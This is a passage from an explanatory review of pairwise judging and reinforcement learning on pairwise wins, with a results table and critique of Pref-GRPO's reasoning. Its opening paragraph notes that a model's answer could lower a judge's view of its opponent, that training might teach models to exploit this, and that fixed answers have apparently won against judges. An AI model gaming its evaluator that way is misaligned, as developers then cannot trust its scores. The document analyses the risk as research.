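In ordinary pairwise judging, the two answers come from separate runs and neither can refer to the other. An answer could still lower the judge's assessment of its opponent, for example by setting a standard that the opponent happens not to meet. Tripathi and colleagues found that a judge's assessment of an answer does depend on the other answers it sees. When a judge ranked three answers, replacing one reversed its preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and the order. Training might teach models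 to exploit this, but that is unproven. Zheng and colleagues' fixed answers may be a deliberate example, since a confused judge gives the opponent no credit for a real answer, but a win rate doesn't show whether a fixed answer won by raising its own assessment or by lowering its opponent's.

### Training on wins instead of grades

Several recent methods use pairwise wins as the reward in reinforcement learning. Most build on GRPO, a training method that generates a group of outputs for each prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs that scored above the mean more probable and those below it less probable.

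In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this to the image generator FLUX.1-dev. (This Wang is not the one who studied reward transformations.) They argue that pointwise reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, and that dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns these small differences into strong training signals. They instead had a reward model compare every pair of images in a group of eight, and used each image's share of wins as its reward. The first two score columns in the table are benchmarks of how well images match their prompts, and the last is the average score from UnifiedReward, one of the pointwise reward models.

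| Training reward | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | UnifiedReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 48.17 | 3.04 |
| HPSv2, pointwise | 58.77 | 46.77 | 3.09 |
| UnifiedReward, pointwise | 63.62 | 50.20 | 3.14 |
| Share of pairwise wins | 69.46 | 51.85 | 3.26 |

Training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, and training on UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark ones. The images trained on wins had neither fault.

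The results are good, but the explanation is doubtful. If four images get scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03, GRPO's normalization turns these into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If pairwise comparisons rank the images in the same order, their shares of wins are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalize to the same four numbers. Counting wins therefore amplifies trivial differences just as much. The improvement could come from more accurate rankings. The pairwise comparisons also used a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it decides. A cleaner test would use the same model to score the images and to compare them.

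In the last column, images from the model trained on wins have a higher UnifiedReward score than images from the model trained on that score directly. Pushing the score too far would not by itself explain this, because the model trained on it should then have scored highest. Pointwise training may have been a poor way to raise even the score it optimized, at least on new prompts.

When rewards are shares of wins, a developer who watches only the rewards can't tell whether training is working. If every comparison has a winner, the average share in a group is always one half, whether the outputs are all excellent or all poor. The best of eight bad images still gets a reward close to 1. The generator can't raise one image's reward by making the others worse, though, because it produces each image separately.

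Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for 8 outputs and 120 for 16. *ArenaRL* (2026) trains AI agents on wins. It treats the full set of comparisons as the gold standard and looks for tournaments that come close to it with fewer comparisons. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new output only with the best, the median and the worst so far. An output's share of wins then depends partly on its opponents, so the method fits Bradley–Terry rewards to the results to account for their strength.

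This correction assumes that a single reward can describe the judge's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. If a judge favours the first-named answer 70% of the time in all three comparisons, the sum is about 2.5, and no set of rewards fits. Tripathi and colleagues found preferences that did not form a consistent order in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. *RRC* (2026) handles such cycles by choosing the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons, giving more weight to comparisons where the judge's repeated votes agree.
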